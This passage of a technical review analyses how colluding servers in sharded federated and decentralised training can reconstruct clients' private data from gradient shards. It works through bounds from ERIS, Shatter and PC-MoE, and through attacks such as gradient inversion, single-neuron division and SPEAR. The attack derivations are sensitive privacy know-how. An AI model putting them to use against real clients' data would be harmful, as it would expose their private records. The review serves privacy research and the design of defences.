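# Collusion thresholds in sharded model training: how the number of colluding servers changes reconstruction risk

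## Sharded training and what colluding servers can see

Sharded training splits a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, across several servers. Engineers have long done this because one machine often cannot hold or update a large model. Some researchers now also propose it as a privacy measure. A server with a tenth of the parameters receives only a tenth of what each data owner sends, which may be too little to reconstruct the owner's data. This protection depends on the servers not sharing their parts. Colluding servers pool their parts, and the question is how many must do so before they can reconstruct private training data or the model itself.

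### One round of federated learning

Most privacy work on sharding starts from federated learning, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed for phones. The data stay on the phone. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients (the data owners). Each of these clients computes the parameter changes that would make the model fit its own data better and sends them to the server as its client update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and applies the average to the model before starting the next round.

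In the simplest variant, the client's update is a gradient, which gives the slope of the model's error on the client's data with respect to each parameter. In federated averaging, the client first takes several training steps on its own, and the update is the total change in the parameters. Either way, the update has one entry per parameter, which comes to 1,663,370 entries for one of the digit-recognition networks in the 2016 experiments.

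McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that if the model's input only records which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected dense networks to be harder to attack, but conceded that attacks were still possible.

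### Cutting the update into shards

In the sharded version, A servers replace the single server. *ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) describes the split using A masks, one per server. Each mask is a list of zeros and ones as long as the list of parameters, with ones marking the parameters that belong to that server. The masks are disjoint and complete, meaning that every parameter belongs to exactly one server. A client multiplies its update by each mask, entry by entry, and sends each server the entries its mask selects. All clients use the same masks in a round, so each server receives entries for the same parameters from every client.

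Averaging treats each parameter separately, which is why the cut costs no accuracy. Take six parameters, two clients and three servers:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First client's update | 4, 0 | 2, −2 | 6, 1 |
| Second client's update | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Average | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

Each server applies its average to its slice of the model and sends the new slice to all clients, who join the slices. The result is the model that a single server would have produced from the full updates. Fenoglio and colleagues stress that the two models match algebraically, so this holds however much the clients' data differ and however many local steps each client takes.

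Server 1 receives the 4 and the 0 from the first client's update and can link them to that client, but it never receives the other four numbers. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the servers the sum of the client updates but no single update, would hide those two values from the server. Plain sharding does not include this protocol, but a system can run it inside each shard with extra overhead.

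Pipeline training instead splits the network by depth, giving each participant a consecutive block of layers. Each participant runs its block on the intermediate results from the previous block and passes its own results on. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, class this as model parallelism, in contrast to data parallelism, which divides the dataset among machines. Sharded federated learning has elements of both, since the clients hold the data and the servers divide the parameters, but each client still runs the whole network.

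That difference determines what an attacker could steal. In the sharded federated scheme, every client receives the full model every round, so the secret to protect among participants is the clients' data rather than the weights. In the pipeline setting of *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), the code and even the training data can be public, but the participants want to prevent anyone from obtaining a full set of weights because they hope to recover their costs by charging for the model's use.

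### Rebuilding data from a gradient

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed convincingly that an update can reveal the data used to compute it. It introduced the attack now called gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random noise as a dummy input and a random label, runs them through the model and computes the resulting gradient. Keeping the model fixed, the attacker then repeatedly adjusts the dummy to reduce the squared distance between its gradient and the observed one. When the two gradients match, the dummy tends to match the private example.

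Zhu and colleagues' attack had a mean squared error per pixel below 0.03 on four image datasets, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. With a language model, the attack started from gibberish and recovered almost the exact wording of a conference announcement within 30 iterations. The experiments made the attack easier by using networks with random starting weights, smooth activation functions in place of the usual ones, and small batches. Larger batches took more iterations, partly because the examples in a batch can come in any order.

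The search requires the entire gradient and the entire model, as El-Hindi, Zhao and Binnig point out in *Towards Decentralized Parameter Servers for Secure Federated Learning* (2022). The attacker needs the model to compute the dummy gradient. A server that holds only one shard has neither. A server that is also a client, which both El-Hindi and colleagues and Fenoglio and colleagues allow for, has the model and lacks only the rest of the gradient. It can also estimate something about the rest. With plain gradient descent, subtracting one round's model from the previous round's and dividing by the learning rate gives the average of all clients' updates, over all parameters. If there are only two clients, either can remove its own contribution to recover the other's.

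Each entry in the gradient gives one equation that the guessed input has to satisfy, and with too few equations, many different inputs fit. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, and LeNet-5, the small network that Fenoglio and colleagues train on MNIST, has about 62,000 parameters. If the gradient is split over 50 servers, each still holds about 1,240 equations for 784 unknowns. Many of these equations are near-duplicates or carry almost no signal, so the count doesn't prove that one server can reconstruct the image. But the fact that a server holds only two per cent of the update doesn't by itself show that it can't.

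An attacker can also recover a training example without any search if the network's first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it takes in the entire input x. For a single example, the gradient for a neuron's weights is x times some number, and the gradient for its bias (the constant that the neuron adds) is that same number. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly, provided the example activates the neuron. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this observation. For MNIST, the neuron has 785 parameters, about 0.4 per cent of the update in the smallest network of McMahan and colleagues, which has 199,210. With a batch of examples, the division gives only a weighted mixture of those that activate the neuron, and the hard part of the attack is separating them.

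The current risk of reconstruction from gradients depends a lot on what the attacker may do. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions of the 2019 attack to large batches, to leakage over several rounds and to text. But in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues judge reconstruction by gradient matching improbable for modern image classifiers and object detectors, even when the update comes from a single image. They tested only vision models and left out attackers who have a generative model trained on similar pictures. If gradient matching fails even with the whole gradient, no number of colluding servers will make that attack work.

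Valadi and colleagues also assume an honest-but-curious server. It follows the protocol, without altering the model or the training procedure, but tries to learn all it can from what it legitimately receives. A malicious server sends clients altered parameters that make their updates leak more. Diana and colleagues use this approach to recover exact records from large batches of tabular data. Valadi and colleagues say clients can detect such tampering, but Diana and colleagues cite newer attacks that are harder to detect. Most work on sharding assumes honest-but-curious servers.

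### What a coalition holds

Servers collude in this setting by pooling the shards they receive. If c of the A servers collude, and shards are equal in size and do not overlap, their coalition share q, the fraction of all parameters they cover, is c/A. For example, three servers out of twelve hold a quarter of every client's update. The servers can do this without breaking the protocol, so clients see no sign of it.

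The collusion threshold is the smallest coalition for which a stated reconstruction succeeds, so it depends on what the coalition is trying to reconstruct. One server may be enough to tell whether a person's record was in the training data, even if recovering the record takes nine. An experiment can only show that a coalition of some size is enough for the attack tested, and a better attack may need fewer servers. A guarantee requires a proof that coalitions up to some size cannot succeed. In coded schemes, where each server holds a scrambled share instead of a readable slice, the secrecy threshold t is the size of the largest coalition that provably learns nothing from its shares.

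Success, then, needs a measure. For images El-Hindi and colleagues use structural dissimilarity, or DSSIM. It derives from the structural similarity index SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical:

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

A DSSIM of 0 therefore means a perfect copy. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, El-Hindi and colleagues find reconstructions unrecognisable above about 0.45, which is also roughly what random noise scores. They prefer DSSIM to mean squared error because, they say, it rates a digit with black and white swapped as close to the original. This seems to be wrong, because the standard SSIM formula includes the covariance of the two images, which swapping makes negative. The swapped digit would score about as badly as noise or worse, even though it is perfectly legible.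 So while a low DSSIM is good evidence of a leak, a high one is weaker evidence of safety.

Membership inference tries only to determine whether a given example was in the training data. Its accuracy is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent when there are equally many members and non-members. Fenoglio and colleagues set aside half of each client's data as test examples and put a random half of those into training. They rank the test examples by the model's confidence or by how well their gradients align with what the attacker saw, label the top third members and the bottom third non-members, and ignore the middle. They report the average accuracy over clients in the round where the attack is most accurate. Leaving out the doubtful cases and picking that round both raise the figure, which is reasonable in an audit but makes it a poor estimate of the risk to a random person.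 Hiding the updates will not bring the figure down to 50 per cent, because the finished model itself leaks a little information.

Mutual information, the most abstract of the measures, is the number of bits that the colluders' view reveals about a client's dataset. It is zero when the two are independent. Theorists like it because they can prove upper bounds on it that hold for every attack. However, some bits are more harmful than others. Whether a given person is in the dataset is at most one bit, while a raw CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. An upper bound of a few hundred bits therefore makes wholesale copying of photographs implausible, but it does not rule out revealing whether someone is in the dataset.

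### Three curves and four views

Plot any of these measures against the size of the coalition and the curve can take three shapes. With ten servers they look like this:

| Shape | 1 server | 5 servers | 9 servers | 10 servers | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | a ceiling on leaked bits that is proportional to the coalition share |
| Sudden | nothing | nothing | everything | everything | a coded scheme with t = 6, in which any seven shares suffice |
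| High from the start | the exact input | the same | the same | the same | one server holds a first-layer neuron whole, and the update comes from one example |

Reconstruction risk has a clear threshold only when it rises suddenly as more servers collude. If it rises gradually, the threshold depends on a chosen cutoff, such as a DSSIM of 0.45. If the risk is already high with one server, the threshold is one, and adding servers to the system helps only if it splits up the parameters that matter for reconstruction. The same system can also show different curves for different measures. For example, the upper bound on leaked bits may rise evenly with the number of colluding servers, while reconstructed images remain noise for most of that range and then become recognisable.

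Researchers disagree about how reconstruction risk changes with the number of colluding servers. Fenoglio and colleagues, who developed ERIS, and El-Hindi and colleagues, who developed P2Sharding, hold that risk grows with the share of the model that the colluders cover. A second view is that the size of the share doesn't matter, because a few well-chosen parameters are enough for reconstruction. Cryptographers would add that readable slices leak something at any size, and that only coded shares give a real threshold. Long and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the number of colluders in an open network, where one attacker can join repeatedly under new names (Sybil identities) and collect the parts of the model one by one. They designed Unextractable Protocol Models to counter this problem.

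## The case that risk grows with the coalition's share

A coalition that holds more of a client update has more information with which to reconstruct the client's data. A guarantee based on this would count the entries that the colluders see and limit how much each entry can reveal about the data. It would need no cryptography and would cover even attacks not yet invented.

### Counting the entries

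In P2Sharding, c colluding servers know the union of their shards. El-Hindi and colleagues state that if no shard has more than s parameters, these servers see at most c × s entries of a client's update. They give no proof, but the bound follows because the union can't be larger than the shards' combined size. They treat collusion as equivalent to merging several shards into one larger shard, and they suggest smaller shards where operators expect more colluders.

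With ten equal shards that do not overlap, three colluders hold exactly 30 per cent. The words "at most" matter when shards differ in size or overlap. One of P2Sharding's methods of dividing a model keeps neighbouring layers on different servers, which can make one shard larger than the others. If three shards hold 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the parameters, a single dishonest server sees either a quarter or a half of the update, so it is only safe to plan for a half. ERIS can also give stronger machines larger shards, and Fenoglio and colleagues concede that the largest shard then determines the worst-case leakage.

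Overlap arises when a designer stores each parameter on several servers, so that training can continue if one of them fails. The coalition then misses a parameter only if every server with a copy is honest. For r copies of each parameter on A servers and a random coalition of c servers, the average coalition share is

q = 1 − C(A − c, r) / C(A, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten servers, two copies and three colluders, this gives 1 − 21/45, or 53 per cent.

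| Colluders out of ten | One copy of each parameter | Two copies of each parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 78% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |

The figures for two copies are averages over random coalitions, and a particular coalition's share depends on how the copies are laid out. Suppose the ten servers form five pairs, with both members of a pair holding the same fifth of the model. Three colluders see 60 per cent of the model if they come from three different pairs but only 40 per cent if two of them are partners, and five colluders from five different pairs hold all of it. If the designer instead spreads the copies evenly over all 45 possible pairs of servers, any three colluders see 53 per cent, and it takes nine to hold the whole model. A second copy may not be worth the extra exposure. Fenoglio and colleagues kept one copy of each shard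 and found accuracy nearly unchanged with up to 70 per cent of the servers dropping out, although training took longer.

### Fixed and redrawn assignments

These counts cover a single round, but training takes many. If the system redraws the assignments at random each round, every server gradually receives more of the model's positions. With ten servers, the probability that a server is not assigned a given parameter in a given round is 0.9. After 20 rounds, a server has received 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, of all positions. Three colluding servers together have received 83 per cent after five rounds and 97 per cent after ten.

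The entries come from different updates, though. The model changes between rounds, and the client may train on different examples, so the colluders can't simply join the entries into one gradient. How closely they can approximate one depends on the client. If a hospital trains on the same few scans every round with a small learning rate, its gradients will be similar in neighbouring rounds, and a mix of old and new entries may be nearly as useful as a complete gradient from one round.

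ERIS keeps the servers and their shards fixed throughout training to limit the model positions that any one server accumulates. It reassigns shards only when a server becomes unavailable. Over 20 rounds, a server in a group of ten receives as many entries as two full updates contain, whether or not the shards change between rounds. With fixed shards, all of those entries come from the same tenth of the model. However, a server with an especially revealing shard keeps it throughout training.

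### From entries to bits

To get from the number of entries to the amount learned, Fenoglio and colleagues use mutual information. Their proof rests on the chain rule, by which two observations together reveal what the first reveals plus whatever the second adds for someone who already knows the first. In symbols,

I(D; X, Y) = I(D; X) + I(D; Y | X)

where D is the client's dataset and the vertical bar means "given".

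Take a single server. In each round it receives the entries of the update that survive two masks. One mask selects its shard. The other belongs to an optional compression step, in which the client keeps each entry with probability p and drops the rest at random. (With compression on, clients send the difference between the update and a running reference instead of the update itself, but the proof works the same way.) It has five steps:

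1. Let the server know the masks as well as the entries. Extra knowledge can only increase what it learns, so a ceiling for this better-informed server also holds for the real one.
2. Apply the chain rule over the rounds. The total is a sum of T terms, one per round, each giving what that round adds to all earlier ones.
3. Remove the masks' own contribution, which is zero because the masks do not depend on the data.
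4. Apply the chain rule again within each round, entry by entry. Each entry adds at most C_max bits, where C_max is the most that any one entry can add, in any round, given the server's past observations and any set of other entries from the same update.
5. Count the entries. A model with n parameters exposes np/A entries per round to one server on average. Multiplying by C_max and by T gives the total.

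The result is their Theorem 3.3, which limits what one server learns to nT(p/A)C_max bits. For a coalition, the only change is in the last step. Since the shards do not overlap, c servers together see c times as many entries, and Corollary D.2 follows:

I(D; everything the coalition receives) ≤ nT(pc/A)C_max

If all A servers collude, sharding offers no protection against reconstruction, and only compression still helps. If shards overlap, the same argument applies with the coalition's share q in place of c/A.

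The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The colluders are honest-but-curious.
- Given what the coalition has already seen, the masks are independent of the client's data and of its update. Fixed shards and random dropping satisfy this. A client that sends only its largest entries violates it, because the choice of entries then depends on the data.
- The masks expose np/A entries to each server on average, which means equal shards.
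- A single finite C_max covers every entry, round and possible history. For a coalition it has to cover the joint history of all its members.
- The colluders' view consists of the shards that clients send them, plus the masks.

The last assumption fails in ERIS itself, because its servers are also clients and can recover the average update over all parameters from two successive models. Suppose ten clients also act as the ten servers, and nine of them collude. By Corollary D.2, they get 90 per cent of the tenth client's update. But they can compute the average update for the missing shard from the new model, subtract their own nine contributions and recover the other 10 per cent exactly. With fewer colluders, the subtraction leaves the sum of several honest clients' updates. This sum reveals less, but the theorem still doesn't cover it.

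El-Hindi and colleagues try to make the subtraction unreliable. In one version of P2Sharding, the servers apply updates asynchronously and in no common order, so a downloaded model mixes shards from different moments. In another, each server deliberately sends an outdated copy of its shard. Both versions add noise to the gradient that an attacker recovers by subtraction, but neither has a bound like the one for the shards.

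### A linear ceiling over a curve of unknown shape

Fenoglio and colleagues conclude from the corollary that collusion weakens protection gradually, with no abrupt loss at some fixed coalition size. That is true of the upper bound on leakage, but the actual leakage can follow a different pattern below that bound.

If ten servers each hold a copy of the same private bit, the first server's entry reveals the whole bit, yet the ceiling, C_max, rises from one bit to ten as the others join. In a second example, one server holds a random coin toss and another holds the private bit, flipped if the toss came up heads. Neither entry alone reveals anything about the private bit, but together they determine it. C_max is again one bit for one server and two for both, because it must allow for an entry that becomes revealing once another is known.

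The entries of a plain gradient overlap heavily in what they reveal, since thousands of them derive from the same few training examples. If the noise in different entries is independent once the data are fixed, which is the case that Fenoglio and colleagues work out in detail, each further server in a round adds on average no more information than the one before it. Three random servers out of ten then hold, on average, at least 30 per cent of what the whole update reveals. The corollary limits a coalition with 30 per cent of the entries to 30 per cent of a theoretical maximum, nTpC_max. That maximum may be far more than the update actually reveals, so the coalition can still get more than 30 per cent of the information in the update.

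### When the ceiling is informative

No observation can reveal more information about a dataset than the dataset contains. Once nT(pc/A)C_max exceeds that amount, which happens quickly for large models, the bound still holds but adds no further limit on what the coalition can learn.

One of the ERIS experiments fine-tunes GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on news articles with ten servers. Without compression, each server receives 130 million entries of a client's update per round. If a client has 128 articles of 4,000 characters each, and each character carries about one bit of information because English text is highly predictable, the articles contain roughly half a million bits. For one server and one round, the ceiling is below that only if C_max is under 0.004 bits. Training ran for two to four rounds, and over four rounds C_max would have to be under 0.001 bits. With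 three colluding servers over four rounds, it would have to be under about 0.0003 bits.

Compression relaxes the requirement on C_max. In the compressed version of this experiment, clients sent only 1 per cent of their entries, so one server saw 1.3 million entries per round. C_max may then be as high as 0.39 bits for one round or 0.1 bits for four.

Fenoglio and colleagues estimated C_max on a much smaller task, with LeNet-5 (61,706 parameters) and handwritten digits from MNIST. They stopped training just before rounds 1, 125 and 250. At each stop they drew 40 datasets of 64 digits and computed 20 updates per dataset, each from a random batch of 16. An entry reveals a lot if it differs much more between datasets than between batches from the same dataset. On the assumption of independent Gaussian noise, the estimate for each entry is

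½ log₂(1 + variance between datasets / variance within a dataset)

Across LeNet-5's entries, the median was 0.1774 bits, 99 per cent were at or below 0.3315, and the largest value was 0.5172. The choice of dataset affected the entry with the largest value about as much as the choice of batch did. Nobody has measured whether GPT-Neo's entries reveal as much as that one. If they did, the bound for the news articles would be uninformative even with compression and a single curious server.

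For the digits, the outcome depends on compression. With 50 servers, 250 rounds, and each client sending about one entry in 251, a server receives about 1,229 entries of a client's updates over training. At 0.5172 bits per entry, these can reveal at most 635.7 bits, whereas the client's 64 images take up 401,408 bits as raw pixels.

| Colluders out of 50 | Ceiling with compression | Ceiling without compression |
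|---|---|---|
| 1 | 636 bits | 159,572 bits |
| 3 | 1,907 bits | 478,715 bits |
| 50 | 31,787 bits | 7,978,586 bits |

With compression, the ceiling stays well below the raw size of the images even if every server colludes. Without it, three colluders out of fifty are enough to push the ceiling above the raw size, and the images contain less information than their raw size because most of their pixels are black. Compression therefore tightens the bound more than sharding does here, since it divides the count by 251 and sharding divides it by 50.

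Even 636 bits is enough for membership inference on all 64 images, which takes at most one bit per image. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the leakage is spread evenly across the images. Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the client's dataset as a whole, unlike differential privacy, which protects individual records by adding noise.

They also decline to call 635.7 bits a certified bound, since 0.5172 is only the largest value observed at three moments in training. The noise model has a more serious problem. If the only randomness in an update is the choice of 16 images out of 64, each dataset has about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ possible batches, or 49 bits of randomness, which is too little to supply independent noise for 61,706 entries. An attacker who sees several entries may be able to work out much of the noise they share, and the next entry could then reveal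 far more than half a bit.

A looser ceiling requires neither the noise model nor an estimate of C_max. ERIS transmits each entry as a 32-bit number, so C_max can't exceed 32. With compression, one server's ceiling is then about 39,000 bits, and the total stays below the raw size of the images for up to ten colluders out of fifty. This ceiling is far weaker than the 636-bit one, and it still leaves out what colluders learn from the full model.

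### Shatter's chunks

*Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea without servers. In this setting, the participants, called nodes, send their trained models directly to one another and average what they receive. In the paper's system, Shatter, each node runs several virtual nodes, which are extra processes that send and receive on its behalf. The node splits its model into equal chunks, one for each virtual node. The virtual nodes exchange chunks with randomly chosen partners, which change every round, and the recipients cannot tell which real node a chunk came from.

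With more virtual nodes, a node is less likely to receive another node's entire model in a round (Theorem 2), and the expected number of parameters it receives also falls (Theorem 3). The second effect can be tiny. Suppose there are 100 nodes and each virtual node sends its chunk to four others. With one virtual node per real node, a curious node has a 4.04 per cent chance of receiving a given victim's whole model in a round and otherwise receives none of it, so its expected share is also 4.04 per cent. With 16 virtual nodes per real node, the expected share is still 3.95 per cent.

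Shatter makes it practically impossible for an attacker to receive all 16 chunks of a model in one round, but it raises the chance of receiving at least one from 4 per cent to nearly half. This protects against an attacker who needs a large share of the model, but helps one who needs only a sixteenth. Repeated rounds also help the attacker. Shatter keeps the division into chunks fixed while the partners change, so an attacker can eventually receive every chunk position from the same victim. The attacker would still have to work out which chunks belong together, which colluding servers in ERIS do not have to do.

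Theorem 4 is the information bound. It limits the mutual information between the d parameters that a node has received and the rest of the victim's model to

Γ · B̂^d · d^(d/2)

where Γ and B̂ depend on how the parameters vary together. Biswas and colleagues assume that the parameters follow a joint Gaussian distribution, that no entry of its covariance matrix exceeds a fixed number, and that the variation left in the received parameters, once the unseen ones are given, stays between two positive limits. They also assume that the relevant covariance matrices are positive definite, which rules out parameters that are exact combinations of others.

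This bound grows much faster than in proportion to the number of parameters. With Γ and B̂ both set to 1, it is 16 for four parameters, 100,000 for ten and about 10¹³ for twenty. For a chunk with thousands of parameters, it is too large to be useful in practice. The mutual information it bounds also measures how well the received parameters predict the missing ones, rather than privacy risk. It is zero when an attacker holds the complete model, because there are no missing parameters to predict, even though exposure is greatest then.

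Biswas and colleagues assume that nodes do not collude, but their bound depends only on how many parameters the attacker has, and the attacker already pools what its own virtual nodes receive. One could therefore treat several colluding nodes as a single node that receives larger chunks, with d as the size of the union of their chunks. The bound would then cover coalitions, but it would be no more informative.

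### The capped risk in PC-MoE

Zhang, Ding and Low (2025) assume in *PC-MoE* that risk is proportional to the coalition's share. They divide a mixture-of-experts language model, in which a routing network sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Each party keeps its own copy of the rest of the model and hosts an equal share of the experts. The colluders are hosts that see the signals and gradients passing through their own experts.

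Suppose the router picks k experts at random in each layer, and c of the A hosts collude. The probability that the coalition owns at least one of the chosen experts is

1 − (1 − c/A)^k

which is never more than kc/A. With eight hosts and two experts per token, it is 23 per cent for one host, 44 per cent for two and 75 per cent for four. This part is ordinary probability and follows from random routing.

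Zhang and colleagues then assume that if an attacker has a chance q of reconstructing the training example from one expert's gradient, b experts' gradients give a chance of at most b × q, capped at the chance with the gradients of all experts. Nothing supports this assumption beyond its plausibility, and it can fail. For example, if one gradient is useless but two together are enough to reconstruct the example, q is zero, so the assumed limit for two gradients is wrongly zero as well.

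They also assume that large coalitions are rare, with each additional member multiplying the probability by a factor γ below 1. Averaging over all coalition sizes gives, for a large number of hosts, a risk per training step of at most

(k/A) · γ/(1 − γ) · min(kq, cap)

With two experts, eight hosts and γ = 0.5, the factor in front of the last term is 0.25, which is the fourfold reduction that Zhang and colleagues report. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 2.25, and the formula no longer gives a reduction. Zhang and colleagues treat γ as adjustable and do not estimate it from real networks, so the fourfold figure depends on the assumption that collusion is already unlikely.

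The model also understates how often a host receives data from a training example. The router chooses experts for each token, and an example contains many tokens, so the 23 per cent chance of a hit applies to a token rather than an example. If the choices are independent, a single host out of eight has a 99.97 per cent chance of receiving at least one token from a 30-token question in each expert layer, though it still receives only about a quarter of the tokens in that layer. Zhang and colleagues also use the same q throughout, which treats every expert's gradient as equally useful to an attacker, whichever layer it comes from.

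## The case that a few well-chosen parameters are enough

The ERIS bound limits the leakage from each entry of a client update to the same number of bits, so under the bound, the risk from a coalition grows only with the number of entries it holds. In a real update, some entries reveal far more than others. Certain small groups of entries contain a complete copy of the training example, and a server that holds one of these groups can recover the example without colluding.

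### One neuron is enough

A dense layer (another name for a fully connected one) computes z = Wx + b from its input x, using a matrix of weights W and a vector of biases b. Let δ be the error vector, whose entry δᵢ is the slope of the model's error L with respect to zᵢ. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the error only through zᵢ, and a small increase in the weight raises zᵢ by xⱼ times as much. By the chain rule, a single training example gives

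∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ

The weight gradient is therefore the outer product of δ and x, with one row per neuron, so dividing an active neuron's row by its bias gradient recovers the input.

A network for MNIST digits with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters, and each hidden neuron accounts for 785 of them, or about 1 per cent. If an operator gives each of 100 servers one hidden neuron, every server whose neuron is active can recover the whole digit by itself by dividing the neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient. The output layer has more parameters, 1,010, but reveals less about the digit. The same division there yields only the 100 hidden activations, which provide at most 100 equations for 784 pixels.

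Phong and colleagues warned in 2017 that even a small portion of a gradient can leak data in this way. An obvious defense is to spread each neuron's parameters across many servers.

### Scattered entries of a rank-one matrix

Scattering helps less than one might expect, because the rows are all multiples of the same input. Suppose a server knows four of the six entries in this small weight gradient:

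| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6 | 2 | ? |
| Neuron 2 | ? | 5 | 10 |

The first row shows that pixel 1 is three times as bright as pixel 2, and the second shows that pixel 3 is twice as bright as pixel 2. The pixels are in the ratio 3:1:2, so the missing entries are 4 and 15. This works because pixel 2 has a known entry in both rows. In general, each known entry links one neuron to one pixel, and any pixels connected by a chain of links are known up to a common scale. The bias counts as one more pixel with a value of 1, so a known bias entry in the chain also fixes the scale. Without one, the server can recover the picture but not its overall brightness.

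If the 784-100-10 network is divided at random into 100 equal shards, each server holds about eight of the 785 entries that each first-layer neuron has, including its bias. That is enough to link nearly all the neurons. Each pixel has 100 entries in the first layer, one per neuron, and the probability that a given server holds none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. One server therefore recovers about 63 per cent of the pixels, two colluding servers recover 87 per cent, and five recover 99 per cent.

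These figures come from a calculation that makes generous assumptions: the client computes its update on one example, the first layer is dense, no pixel is zero, every neuron is active, no noise is added, and the servers know which parameter each number belongs to. Real digit images are mostly black, and a neuron with the usual ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative values, is inactive for about half of all inputs at the start of training. A zero entry can show that a pixel is black, but it can't link two neurons. The right-hand column below assumes that half the neurons are inactive and four pixels in five are black, and treats the links as a large random graph.

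| Colluders out of 100 | Pixels recovered, no zeros | Non-black pixels recovered, with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | only small, separate groups |
| 2 | 87% | 57% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% |
| 10 | over 99% | 99% |

With zeros, the threshold is only two servers, because one falls just short of the point where the links join up and two pass it. A designer who treats the coalition's share as the risk would underestimate the risk from two servers, putting it at 2 per cent.

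For text, scattering can backfire. In a language model, the non-zero gradient entries that give away a client's words are in the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word. Zhu and colleagues call this leakage "shallow", since it reveals the words but not their order. BERT, a language model from 2018, has 768 embedding entries per word. If an operator scatters these over 100 servers at random, any one server misses a given word with probability 0.99⁷⁶⁸, or 0.04 per cent. Each of the hundred servers then learns practically the full list of words. Had one server held the whole embedding layer, the other 99 would not have learned it this way. (The calculation does not apply to models that reuse the embedding layer to predict the next word, because every word then receives a gradient.)

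### Larger batches need a larger share

With a batch of b examples, the weight gradient is the sum (or average) of b outer products, so its rank is at most b. A matrix of rank b with m rows and n columns has b(m + n − b) free numbers, and a coalition that knows fewer entries than that generally can't fill in the rest. In the first layer of the 784-100-10 network, with the biases as an extra column, that count is 1.1 per cent of the entries for one example, 11 per cent for ten and 53 per cent for fifty. With a hundred or more examples, the known entries no longer constrain the missing ones.

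The coalition also needs at least b entries for each pixel. With ten examples, only about 55 per cent of the pixels have that many if ten of the hundred servers collude, but nearly all do if twenty collude.

Even the complete matrix doesn't give the individual inputs. For two examples,

δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ = ½(δ₁ + δ₂)(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ + ½(δ₁ − δ₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ

so the sum and the difference of two photographs explain the gradient as well as the photographs themselves. The matrix determines only the span of the inputs, meaning all the mixtures that one can make from them. For a long time researchers assumed that this ruled out exact recovery for batches.

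*SPEAR* (2024) introduced an attack that separates the mixtures by using the inactive neurons. If a ReLU neuron is inactive for an example, the corresponding entry of that example's error vector is zero, so about half of each error vector consists of zeros. A mixture of several error vectors has far fewer. The attack works as follows:

1. Factor the weight gradient into two matrices, L with b columns and R with b rows. These contain the error vectors and the inputs, but mixed.
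2. Pick b − 1 neurons at random and find the combination of L's columns that is zero at all of them.
3. Apply this combination to every neuron. If about half the results are zero, it is probably the error vector of a single example. If not, discard it.
4. Repeat until there are b different error vectors, use the bias gradient to fix their scales, and solve for the inputs.

Step 2 succeeds only if all the chosen neurons are inactive for the same example. The chance of this is about one in 50 for a batch of ten and one in 670,000 for a batch of 25. On a graphics processor, the attack still recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs exactly, in around a minute each, from networks up to 2,000 neurons wide. Picking neurons at random would have practically no chance of working for a batch of 150.

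*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picking with an optimisation. It starts from a random combination of L's columns and adjusts it to minimise the sum of its entries' absolute values, which favours combinations whose entries are mostly zero. In networks 4,000 neurons wide, the attack recovered all 100 test batches of 150 CIFAR-10 images essentially pixel for pixel. With batches of 210, it succeeded in only 7 per cent of cases.

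The limit depends on the number of neurons, since each row of the gradient is one more sample from which to identify the error vectors. This matters for sharding. A coalition that holds 200 first-layer neurons whole faces the same algebra as an attacker on a layer with only 200 neurons. The results in *SPEAR++* for narrower networks therefore suggest what a coalition could do with part of the 4,000-wide network, which has about 44 million parameters:

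| First-layer neurons held whole | Share of all parameters | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.4% | 20 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 6.9% | 65 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 28% | 150 | 100% |

The last two columns come from experiments on complete layers of each width, and applying them to a coalition is an inference. If that inference holds, the size of a coalition matters again once clients use batches, but the relevant measure is its share of the first layer. A coalition with the other 72 per cent of the parameters could at best use the same method to recover the inputs of a later layer, and would still have to work back from those to the images.

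### Text from half a per cent of a model

Most of a language model's parameters are in its transformer layers. Each layer has a feed-forward part and an attention part, which uses query, key and value matrices to compute how words influence one another. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Li, Xu and Dras, 2024) tests whether an attacker can reconstruct text from the gradient of a single layer, or of a single matrix within it. It uses the gradient matching of Zhu and colleagues, but compares the dummy and real gradients only for the parameters whose gradients the attacker sees. The attacker knows the whole model and uses a second language model to help order the recovered words.

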